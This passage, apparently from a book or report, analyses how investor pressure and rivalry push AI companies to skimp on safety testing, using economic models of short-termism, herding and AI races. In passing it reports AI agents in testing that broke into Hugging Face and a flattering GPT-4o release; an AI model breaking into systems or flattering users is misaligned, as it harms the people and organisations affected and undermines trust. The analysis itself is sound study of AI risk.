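A faulty sensor triggered MCAS in October 2018 and again in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Overoptimistic engineering and weak FAA supervision also contributed, so customer pressure was not the only cause.

Southwest did want to avoid simulator training, and Boeing had put a price on it. Some other airlines had few simulators to use. But shortly after the FAA approved the plane, one airline considered requiring simulator training for its pilots, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked it out of the idea. He later boasted that his efforts to dissuade airlines had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$." Boeing had already spent years telling the public that pilots would not need a simulator. Because it had built both the plane and the sales campaign around the idea that airlines wanted to avoid this training, a customer that asked for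 more safety had become a problem. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

### What investors are expected to want

Executives have long complained that the stock market forces them to think short-term. Many economists doubted this, reasoning that if a manager cuts a good investment to raise this year's profit, the company is worth less, and intelligent investors will see this and pay less for the shares. Michael Jensen argued that managers are short-sighted mainly when they care too little about the share price.

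Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that managers may give up future profits to raise current ones even when investors are never fooled. In the model, investors see a company's profit but can't tell how much of it will last, so they treat a higher profit this year as a sign of higher profits later. Managers can raise this year's profit by cutting investments that outsiders can't tell apart from ordinary running costs, such as extra attention to clients. Investors expect this and discount the profits of every company, including any whose manager holds back, because they can't see the restraint. All managers therefore keep making the cuts. Share prices are right on average, but companies lose good investments. Managers and investors would both prefer that managers kept those investments and investors trusted them to, but then any single manager could gain by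 cheating.

Let *r* be the return that investors require, *s* the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at today's price, and *a* the weight that investors give to this year's profit when they forecast later ones. To add one dollar to this year's profit, managers will give up as much as

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *s*) × (1 + *s* × *a* / *r*)

dollars of next year's. If managers sell nothing, this is just 1 + *r*, and they invest as their shareholders would wish. If *r*, *s* and *a* are all 10%, it is $1.34. Managers will then skip hidden investments that would have returned up to 34%, although shareholders would be glad of anything above 10%. If investors watch current profit more closely and *a* is 50%, the figure rises to $1.83. In this model, Jensen's advice makes things worse, because managers who care more about today's price sacrifice more.

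Safety testing at an AI company is plausibly a hidden investment, because outsiders can't easily separate it from the rest of the research budget and its main benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. But Stein also pointed out that investors in young companies give little weight to current profits, which are a poor guide to later ones. AI companies, some of which still lose a lot of money, may therefore have little reason to cut testing to raise current profits. However, their investors look at other signs, such as revenue growth and whether the newest model beats its rivals, and a company can improve both by releasing early. Before Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares, Mills wrote that both were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

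Stein's theory is hard to test because managers sacrifice investments that company accounts don't show, but workplace injuries are recorded. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from the US workplace safety regulator with the profits that analysts had forecast for each firm. Workers got hurt more often at firms that met the forecast or just beat it than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. Magelssen (2017), in a university news article about the study, put the difference at roughly 12%. Firms that met or just beat their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusually deep cuts in spending that managers could postpone.

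If struggling firms were simply more dangerous places to work, the firms that missed their forecasts should also have had many injuries. Instead, it looks as if some managers close to the target pushed their staff to reach it. The study can't show that any particular injury had this cause, and an AI accident that harms the public differs in many ways from a warehouse injury. But a company usually hears about its own injured workers, and they can claim compensation from it. If pressure to meet investors' forecasts can still lead managers to neglect employees' safety, it could probably lead them to neglect the safety of strangers too.

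### Money that companies have already committed

Investors put a different kind of pressure on a company when it spends their money years before it earns any back. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion to expand AI over five years. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, noted that companies would increasingly have to borrow for this. According to the paper, the boom can last only if AI firms meet high expectations of their earnings.

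A second BIS paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models the spending as a contest for a few dominant positions. A textbook example shows how such a contest leads to waste. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If each spends the amount that earns it the most given what the other spends, both spend $25 billion, split the market evenly and keep $25 billion each. If both had spent $1 billion, they would still have split the market evenly, and each would have kept $49 billion. With four companies, each spends $18.75 billion and keeps only $6.25 billion. The companies overspend because each ignores the losses it causes the others by taking market share from them.

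The BIS model also includes debt and early commitments, and its numbers come from company accounts and published deals. On cautious assumptions, AI companies invest about one and a half times the efficient amount, rising to about three times if lower prices do little to increase demand for AI. The rush to commit money early, often through loans, makes a crash more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper crash. Companies in trouble would all have to sell their specialised hardware at once, at low prices. Fortune (2026) describes related modelling by BIS economists, in which the industry's total gains fall as competition pushes spending up, and could turn negative if things go badly. The economists also worry that one failure could spread to others through circular deals, in which large cloud companies own parts of AI companies that are also their customers.

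These papers are about financial risk and don't discuss whether AI models are safe. Debt could still affect safety by making a delay more dangerous to the company. A company with plenty of cash can put off a release for three months and lose only three months of sales, but one that has borrowed heavily against those sales might miss a payment, and its owners might lose control of the business. The owners of a heavily indebted company also have less to lose from an accident. If a company has $1 trillion of assets and owes $900 billion, the owners' stake is only $100 billion, and any loss beyond that falls on lenders or the public.

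### Can a cautious company stay at the frontier?

Some critics of AI companies conclude that only companies which maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training the best models takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and investors who want a return can pay for. They won't spend billions on a model that its maker may decline to release, especially when they could back a rival that will release its own. A company that starts out with other aims must therefore put profit first or fall behind. If that is right, companies will follow their charters and published safety policies only as long as doing so barely reduces their profits.

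Critics most often cite the example of OpenAI. In November 2023 its board, which had a duty to a charitable mission rather than to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Within days Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

The episode shows that a company's backers and staff can defeat its board, but companies can make some cautious decisions and stay at the frontier. Anthropic did so after refusing some military uses of its models and losing government business, and OpenAI did so after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had spent a great deal to build. Companies with a lead, loyal customers or cash reserves have some room to act on other motives, and it may take years for them to lose ground to competitors as a result. The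 critics' argument is stronger for a company that has fallen behind and needs to raise money soon.

### What can hold a company back

AI companies value a good reputation, so they have a reason to prevent faults that customers notice and can trace to them. This is why the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only days. Boeing had also built an excellent reputation over decades, but it still took a hidden risk. Executives who think an accident is very unlikely will expect their company's reputation to survive. Mills notes that many people, including President Trump, cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason to expect safe AI, but it too can influence only executives who take the danger seriously.

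Businesses that buy AI are harder to please than the public. They can run their own tests for months, demand compensation in their contracts and switch suppliers if a model leaks data or deletes files. They probably push AI companies hard to make models reliable, and some of that work makes models safer for everyone. But a bank has little reason to ask whether the model it uses for its accounts could also help a stranger attack a water company. The 737 MAX shows that even expert buyers, in this case airlines, can want less safety than is good for their own passengers, and that they can't assess what the seller hides. AI models may become harder for buyers to assess. Mills reports that they now reveal less about how they reach their answers.

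Anthropic's ownership structure limits investor pressure more directly. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its co-founders still control most stockholder votes and its trust still chooses most of the board. In Stein's model, managers care about today's share price partly because a hostile buyer might take over the company and force them to sell at that price. Anthropic's founders have little to fear from such a takeover, and impatient shareholders can't vote them out or order them to release a model.

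Shareholders can still lower the share price by selling. Suppose Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and wanted to raise another $100 billion. New investors would get 9.1% of the company. If a reputation for delay had reduced its value to $700 billion, they would get 12.5% for the same money. The founders could accept that, so a lower share price alone need not force them to hurry. They would be in more trouble if investors refused to buy at any reasonable price, which might happen in the kind of crash that the BIS economists describe. A lower share price would also shrink the savings of employees who hold shares, and some might leave for a faster rival.

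The structure allows the founders to be cautious but doesn't require it. If they wanted to hurry and the public shareholders were worried, the same votes would keep the shareholders from stopping them. The structure also doesn't bind customers, who can move to another company while Anthropic waits. The founders could accept that loss for a while, but how long would depend mostly on how much cash the company had when the delay began.

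## How anticipated expectations can multiply risk

A company deciding how long it can delay a release has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime, and its rivals are guessing too. If each company hurries because it expects the others to hurry, a small pressure to move faster may grow into a large one.

Anticipated expectations can multiply risk only if there is strategic complementarity, meaning that more haste at one company makes the others want to hurry more. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) used this idea to explain how an economy can get stuck in a slump because everyone does little when everyone else does little. They showed that the total effect of a disturbance is larger than its effect on any one party if and only if there is complementarity.

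### How a push grows

Suppose we measure a company's risk by the weeks of testing it skips. Let *a* be the number it would skip if it expected its rivals to skip none, and let *b* be the extra weeks it skips for each week it expects of them. Its risk is then

*r* = *a* + *b* × (the risk it expects of others).

If the companies are alike and their expectations are correct, the risk each expects of the others is also *r*, and the equation gives *r* = *a* / (1 − *b*).

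Suppose impatient investors make every company want to skip one week of testing. If *b* is 0.5, each company skips an extra half week because it expects the others to skip one, then a further quarter because it expects their extra half, and so on, for a total of two weeks. If *b* is 0.8, the same pressure makes each company skip five weeks. These values of *b* are illustrations and not estimates. If *b* were 1 or more, the companies would keep cutting until no testing was left.

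A push on one company also affects companies that aren't being pushed directly. With two companies and a *b* of 0.8, a one-week push on one leads it to skip 2.8 weeks and the other to skip 2.2.

The companies can also be wrong about each other. Suppose *a* is one week and *b* is 0.8, but each company thinks the others skip one week more than they really do. Each will then skip nine weeks, believing the others skip ten. Without the mistake, each would have skipped five, so an error of one week adds four. Experience will do little to correct the mistake, because the others now skip almost as many weeks as each company believes.

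Expectations can shrink rather than multiply as people pass them on. If a chief executive seems to want a week cut from testing, and each of three layers of management passes on 80% of the pressure, the testers feel only about half a week of it. The pressure grows only if its effects lead the chief executive to add more, for example by seeing the faster work, deciding that the staff must be comfortable with it and asking for further cuts.

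### How strongly people and companies react

Economists have estimated similar multipliers in other settings. In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) compared how strongly a characteristic predicts behaviour among individuals and among whole groups. At Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random, they found that students had little influence on each other's grades but a good deal on which social groups they joined, with a multiplier of 1.4 for floors of eight students and 2.2 for dormitories of 28. For crime, they estimated multipliers of 1.7 for counties and 8.2 for the whole United States, though they said they did not necessarily believe figures that high. They also note that the multiplier is small unless *b* is at least about a third, and much smaller if people react to what their neighbours are like rather than to what they do. If *b* is 0.8 and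 each company hurries because its rival is rich, however the rival behaves, the multiplier is only 1.8, because one company's haste doesn't make the other hurry more.

Companies seem to react to each other's investments. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017) estimated that firms invest 10% more when their competitors' investment rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms. The effect was stronger in industries with few competitors, like frontier AI, and for smaller firms with less precise information. However, this doesn't show that firms also test less when their competitors invest more.

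*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to the choice AI companies face. In this experiment, pairs of players raced each other. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, advance one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, of 338 players, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds by about 80%, enough to take a player from a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. If that were the whole reaction, *b* would be only about 0.15 and the multiplier less than 1.2.

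This is weak evidence either way. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk or the players' own attitudes to risk would affect their choices. They found neither effect and looked for other patterns afterwards. The players reacted to what an opponent had done rather than to what they expected the opponent to do, and each risked only their own winnings.

### Guessing at other people's guesses

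In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the entrant whose choice came closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant therefore ignored their own taste and picked the faces they expected others to pick. The others were doing the same, so everyone ended up guessing "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be."

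Keynes argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will price it at 20 in three months. Similarly, an investor who privately approves of an AI company delaying a model may still sell its shares because they expect other investors to dislike the delay. An executive who expects such selling may release the model, even if every large shareholder would have been happy to wait.

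Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned the beauty contest into a model. Each person wants to act on the truth but also to do what others do. Let *b* now be the weight on matching others, and 1 − *b* the weight on the truth. Everybody sees the same public signal, and each person also has private information. If *P* is the precision of the public signal and *Q* that of the private information (precision is one divided by the variance of the errors), people give the public signal a weight of

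*P* / (*P* + (1 − *b*) × *Q*).

When the public and private signals are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others, the public signal gets a weight of 0.5, as its precision warrants. If *b*, which measures how much people care about matching, rises to 0.8, that weight rises to 0.83.

A rival's launch or a ranking on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) can act as a public signal. Every company sees it and knows that the others have seen it. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of how much haste is justified, a rival's launch suggests 8 and a company's own unpublished tests suggest 2. If both are equally reliable, the company's best estimate is 5. But if it gives a weight of 0.8 to matching its rivals, it will act as though its best estimate were 7.

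The company is being rational. Its rivals have seen the launch but not the company's tests, so the tests are little help in predicting what the rivals will do. The tests count for half of the company's own estimate, but for only a quarter of its guess at the rivals' average estimate and an eighth of its guess at what the rivals think the average estimate is.

In this model, a desire to match others makes errors in public news more harmful. A ranking that exaggerates the need for haste by one point moves the average company by 0.83 points, compared with 0.5 if companies had no desire to match. The desire doesn't by itself make anybody hastier, because if everyone knew the truth, they would all act on it, however large *b* was.

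Real people probably give public signals less weight than the theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann's *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* reports this result from experiments and attributes it to people taking only a few steps of reasoning. In the example, a company that assumed its rivals would act on their own best estimates would still give the public signal a weight of 0.7, well above 0.5.

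Publishing more information can still improve decisions, even when people overreact to it. Morris and Shin warned central banks that this overreaction can make announcements harmful, but in their model a more precise public signal makes decisions worse only if private information is more than eight times as precise as that signal. The economist Lars Svensson argued in a reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, that their model favours openness. A reliable public test of how dangerous each new AI model is could help a good deal, because AI companies would give its results the same extra weight they give a rival's launch.

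### Keeping quiet and following the crowd

People are sometimes wrong about what those around them want. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately prefer one thing but believe most of the others prefer something else.

Suppose five executives would all like to delay a launch. Each thinks any given colleague has only a 20% chance of agreeing, and doesn't want to speak up without at least two allies. On those estimates, the chance of having at least two allies among the other four is 18%, so all five keep quiet. Each then takes the silence as further evidence that the others want to launch. If they had put each colleague's chance of agreeing at 50%, the chance of having at least two allies would have been 69%, and somebody would probably have spoken up. A secret ballot would have shown them that they all agreed.

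The *Pacing the Frontier* letter may have had a similar effect on AI companies' employees, by showing each of them how many others were worried. But the letter isn't evidence that employees had misjudged each other before. Those who already knew that their colleagues wanted to slow down could still have signed a letter asking the government for help because they expected rival companies to keep going, and a ballot inside one company wouldn't change that.

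An executive might also go ahead with a launch they know is a bad idea to protect their reputation. Keynes remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may ignore important private information and copy other managers' investments because they worry about how the labour market will judge them.

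In a numerical example, two managers at different companies are each equally likely to be a good judge, who reads test results correctly 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows which they are. Everyone initially believes a launch has a 60% chance of going well. The first manager gets encouraging results and launches. The second gets discouraging results, which exactly cancel the first manager's encouraging ones, so the chance is 60% again. The second manager will look like a good judge if the decision turns out to be right. Launching has a 60% chance of being right, against 40% for holding back, so the second manager launches despite the discouraging results.

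Suppose a successful launch earns $200 million, a failed one costs $2 billion, and the chance of failure is 40%. Launching then loses $680 million on average, but the manager's reputation depends on being right, regardless of how much a mistake costs. A third manager also learns nothing from seeing the second one launch, because the second would have launched whatever the tests showed.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required good managers to make the same mistakes, so that a manager would look incompetent for failing alone but only unlucky for failing alongside others. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that herding can happen without this condition, as in the example, which makes it more likely in general. Herding may matter less at AI companies whose founders can't easily lose their jobs, though their senior staff still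 have careers to think about.

### When risk does not multiply

Companies can race without any multiplication. If two rivals each gain $150 million by hurrying, whatever the other does, *b* is zero, and each would hurry even without considering the other's plans. A contest for market share can also lead to waste without complementarity. In the previous chapter's example, two companies each spent $25 billion competing for a $100 billion market. If one raised its spending to $30 billion, the other would do best to cut its own slightly, to about $24.8 billion.

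Heavy spending on AI isn't by itself evidence of a multiplier. According to Fortune, the BIS says the large cloud companies are all making the same bet because they believe only a few of them will dominate the market. This is a shared anticipated expectation, but it could be correct, and each company might make the same bet even if no other company held that expectation.

If *b* is negative, a push gets smaller. With a *b* of −0.5, one week of skipped testing shrinks to two thirds of a week. This could happen if one company's haste let a careful rival win over worried customers, or if a rival had already launched first, leaving less to gain by rushing. Morris and Shin found that people who want to differ from others give too much weight to their private information, rather than too little.

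Shared expectations also have less effect when a company has strong private knowledge of a danger. If the company's own tests were ten times as precise as the public signal, it would give those tests two thirds of the weight even with a *b* of 0.8. In the earlier example, it would then act on a 4 instead of a 7. It would still be hastier than its evidence justified, because it would have settled on about 2.5 if it had no wish to match its rivals.

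The formula applies to caution too. If something made every company want to add a week of testing, a *b* of 0.8 would turn that week into five. If Amodei is right that companies copy each other's responsible practices, that is an example. But companies may not copy caution as readily as risk. Silva (2019), in *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability*, studied how far banks funded assets that are hard to sell with money they might have to repay at short notice, and found that banks copied their peers only when the peers were taking more risk. If AI companies had a *b* of 0.8 for haste and 0.2 for caution, a one-week push towards haste would cut testing by five weeks, while an equal push towards caution would add only one and a quarter. The difference might be smaller for AI companies than for banks, which have a special reason to take risks together because governments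 are more likely to rescue them if many fail at once.

### Leaders who think the risk is worth taking

Perhaps AI companies' leaders would take the same risks whatever they expected others to do. A leader who sincerely thinks a model is safe enough will release it, and we don't need a theory of expectations to explain why.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the game-theoretic explanation as "somewhat overdoing things." They accept that game theory is part of the explanation, and quote Elon Musk saying in 2025 that AI development was happening "whether I do it or not." Before he founded an AI company, Musk had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

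Yudkowsky and Soares think other factors matter more. They say people in the field have got used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Founders also tend to be optimists with a favourite idea for why the hard problems won't be so hard. The people who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies, so the job went to those who had persuaded themselves it would be fine. They add that AI researchers now say China will build the technology if they don't, but that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. If so, some of the fear of rivals may be an excuse people found later.

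Yudkowsky and Soares admit that much of this is guesswork about other people's minds. Amodei's figure also conflicts with the simplest version of the sincere explanation, that leaders think the risk is tiny. It fits better if they think the risk is large but believe they are the best people to handle it.

That belief is sincere, but it also depends on expectations about rivals. Suppose a leader thinks the first company to build very powerful AI will determine how it turns out. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if her company wins carefully, 4% if it wins in a hurry and 10% if her rival wins. Hurrying would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 80%. By her figures, the overall risk is 6% if she is careful and 5.2% if she hurries, so she hurries to reduce the risk. Now suppose her rival believes the same about her, but the two companies are equally safe. Both hurry, neither gains on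 the other, and the real risk rises from 2% to 4%.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A good way to test whether companies' leaders are hurrying because of a rival, or simply think the risk is small, would be to see what they do when that rival slows down unexpectedly for a reason unrelated to danger, such as a data centre fire. Leaders who had been hurrying because of the rival would probably test their models for longer, while those who thought the risk was small would probably carry on as before. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be a poor test because it followed worries about the model itself. Competitors might have become more careful because they took it as a warning about their own models.

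When AI companies speed up together, it's hard to tell whether they are copying each other or all reacting to a common cause, such as new chips or impatience among investors they share. Glaeser and colleagues could rule out such common causes at Dartmouth because the college had assigned roommates at random, but AI companies' rivals aren't randomly assigned. A researcher with access to company records could instead compare how far release dates moved after a public ranking with how far they moved after equally informative private test results. If they moved much more after the ranking, that would suggest that companies were trying to match each other.

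Researchers could also interview leaders in confidence, asking each one how large the risk is, how long they would test if they knew their rivals would wait, and how they think rival leaders would answer. If leaders were far wrong about their rivals' answers, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance. But saying "I would slow down if the others did" sounds responsible and commits a leader to nothing. A signed promise to delay, binding only once every named rival had signed the same promise, would be more convincing. A leader who thought the risk was small would have little reason to sign, while one who was hurrying only because of rivals should be glad to, as long as somebody could check that the rivals were keeping their word.

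## What models of an AI race show

Whether a company would slow down without a binding promise from its rivals depends on what it gains by being first and what it loses in a disaster. Economists and AI researchers have built models to compare these gains and losses, and a game with two companies includes many of the ideas in those models.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 to the winner, and each must choose to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance. A catastrophe would cost each company 200, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is 2% if both are careful, 8% if only one is fast and 15% if both are fast.

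A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 200. If both companies are careful, each gets 50 − 4 = 46. If only one is fast, it gets 80 − 16 = 64, and its careful rival gets 20 − 16 = 4. If both are fast, each gets 50 − 30 = 20.

| A company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 46 | 4 |
| It is fast | 64 | 20 |

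A company gains 18 by being fast instead of careful if its rival is careful, and 16 if its rival is fast. So both choose to be fast and get 20 each, although each would get 46 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. A company that speeds up while its rival is careful reduces the rival's payoff by 42, but it has no reason to take that loss into account.

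### How bad a disaster has to be

Suppose the catastrophe costs each company *D* instead of 200. Being fast still adds 30 to a company's expected winnings, whatever its rival does. It adds 6 percentage points of risk if the rival is careful and 7 if the rival is fast. Being fast is therefore worthwhile against a careful rival only if *D* is below 30 / 0.06 = 500, and against a fast rival only if *D* is below 30 / 0.07, or about 429. If *D* is above 500, both companies are careful. If it is between 429 and 500, each prefers to do the opposite of the other.

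Slightly different probabilities can reverse that last result. If one fast company raised the risk to 10% rather than 8%, a company's haste would add 8 percentage points of risk if its rival were careful, but only 5 if its rival were also fast. The thresholds would then be 375 and 600, and between them each company would want to do the same as the other. This is the strategic complementarity described in the previous chapter, and it arises here because one fast company already creates most of the danger, so the other reduces the risk less by being careful.

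If each company is worth only 300, though, its owners can't lose more than that, and even the risk of losing it all won't make them careful in the original game. Leaders who think a catastrophe could kill them and their families have a stronger reason to hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that even an unlimited shared disaster won't deter anyone from launching. If a developer's rival is about to launch a dangerous system, the developer faces the disaster whether or not it launches too. Because the risk is the same either way, only the prize affects its decision.

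We can reproduce this in the game by setting the risk at 15% whether one company is fast or both are. If its rival is fast, a company then gains 30 more by being fast too, however large *D* is. But if its rival is careful, it gains by being fast only if *D* is below about 231. Above that, the game has two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both fast. Tan gets only the second, worse outcome because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given. As Tan notes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible, because fear of a shared disaster could prevent a race from starting and still fail to stop one that each company believes is under way.

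### Skill, safety and enmity

Real companies choose how much safety to give up, and they may not know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with both features. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's *s*, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

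Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. That could be roughly true for the owners of a company that would go bankrupt either way.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x* / *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds a risk of *x* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

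*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

The same model gives these chances of disaster when teams know more, with *μ* still at 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
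| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak gives up safety to compensate. Similarly, people in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to take more risks when they fell behind. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

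More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize has the same effect. If the winner had to give half the prize to causes that every team valued as much as its own profits, enmity would effectively halve. With five teams and public capabilities, the risk would fall from 67% to 45%.

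The finding about knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that teams choose their level of safety only once. A team that learns its rival is close can respond by taking fewer precautions, but it cannot slow down and see whether the rival slows down too.

### When companies can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to increase their AI's capability, from a complete pause to top speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction *g* of top speed. It represents how capable an AI the world can handle, given its safety research and institutions. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

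Racing means developing flat out. Pacing means that the companies stay level with the threshold. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. If the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold, the outcome depends on how the yearly rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*.

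The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that each company gets when both race instead of pacing. If the rate of disaster is below it, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, and the companies race. The higher cutoff is the growth that a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the rate of disaster is above it, a leading company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either outcome can last.

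For example, suppose that developing at top speed raises a company's own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%, and that a company developing safely moves at half of top speed. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of 2.5% and 15% a year. At 2% a year, which counts as a low risk in this model, the companies race, and the chance of disaster over thirty years reaches 45%. If safe development moved at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 6%, because a company would then gain less by racing.

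Between the cutoffs, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. The outcome therefore depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the previous chapter. Pacing also requires the leader to let the other company catch up. If the threshold is already far below the leader's capability, waiting costs too much and the leader keeps going.

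Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that nobody outside a company sees a new model until some time after the company develops it. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out and reacts. In the example, if investors discount future profits at 10% a year and the disaster rate is 3%, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about six months. At a disaster rate of 5%, the delay can be as long as about two and a half years. Above 15%, pacing can last however long the delay is. Outside evaluators such as METR could help by reporting on models that a company has not yet released.

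Knowledge of a rival can thus be dangerous or useful, depending on what a company can do with it. In Armstrong's race a company can only cut corners, but in ongoing competition it can punish a rival that speeds up, and the fear of punishment keeps both slow. Ongoing competition seems to describe AI companies better today, because they release models every few months and watch each other constantly. A company that believed the next model would permanently decide the race would be closer to Armstrong's case.

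Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model becomes dangerous only when a company releases it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If unreleased models are dangerous too, racing in secret is somewhat less tempting, because the risk starts before the profits do, but it can also cause a disaster before the rival knows that the company is racing. Another important assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If they funded much of the safety research and cut that funding to race, the threshold would rise more slowly during the race, when they needed it to rise faster.

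In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that suspect each other of being willing to race no matter what. If trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

A company with a finished model has to decide whether to release it now or test it further. Choi and colleagues study this choice over two periods. A company that waits can test its model privately, while one that releases finds out for certain whether the model is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. The first company to release keeps more than half of the market if its model proves safe and its rival enters later.

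Suppose a safe model earns $100 million in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million in liability, and each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A company that releases its model now, while the others wait, would lose $10 million on average in the first period. If private tests would catch every unsafe model, the companies as a group should clearly wait.

But releasing first also has value. Suppose the first company keeps 70% of the market instead of half, and there is a 33% chance that both models are safe. (That chance is higher than if the two risks were unrelated, because the companies build their models in similar ways.) The extra fifth of the market is then worth $6.6 million on average. That doesn't cover the $10 million loss from releasing early alone, so a company that expects its rival to wait will also wait. If the rival releases now, however, the companies split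 the market and the liability. Releasing then loses the company only $5 million, while waiting loses it $6.6 million, so it prefers to release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first company could keep 90% of the market, each company would release early whatever it expected the other to do.

This race is more likely when the companies' models are similar. A lead over a rival is valuable only if the rival's model also turns out to be safe. If the two models' risks were unrelated, both would be safe only 20% of the time, the lead would be worth $4 million, and both companies would wait.

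The fear of missing out in this example depends on assuming that two companies releasing together each face half the liability. If each had to pay the full $100 million for an unsafe model, a company releasing alongside a rival would lose $32.5 million on average in the first period, and neither would follow the other. A company that causes a disaster may well owe just as much when it has a competitor, so this part of the result looks fragile.

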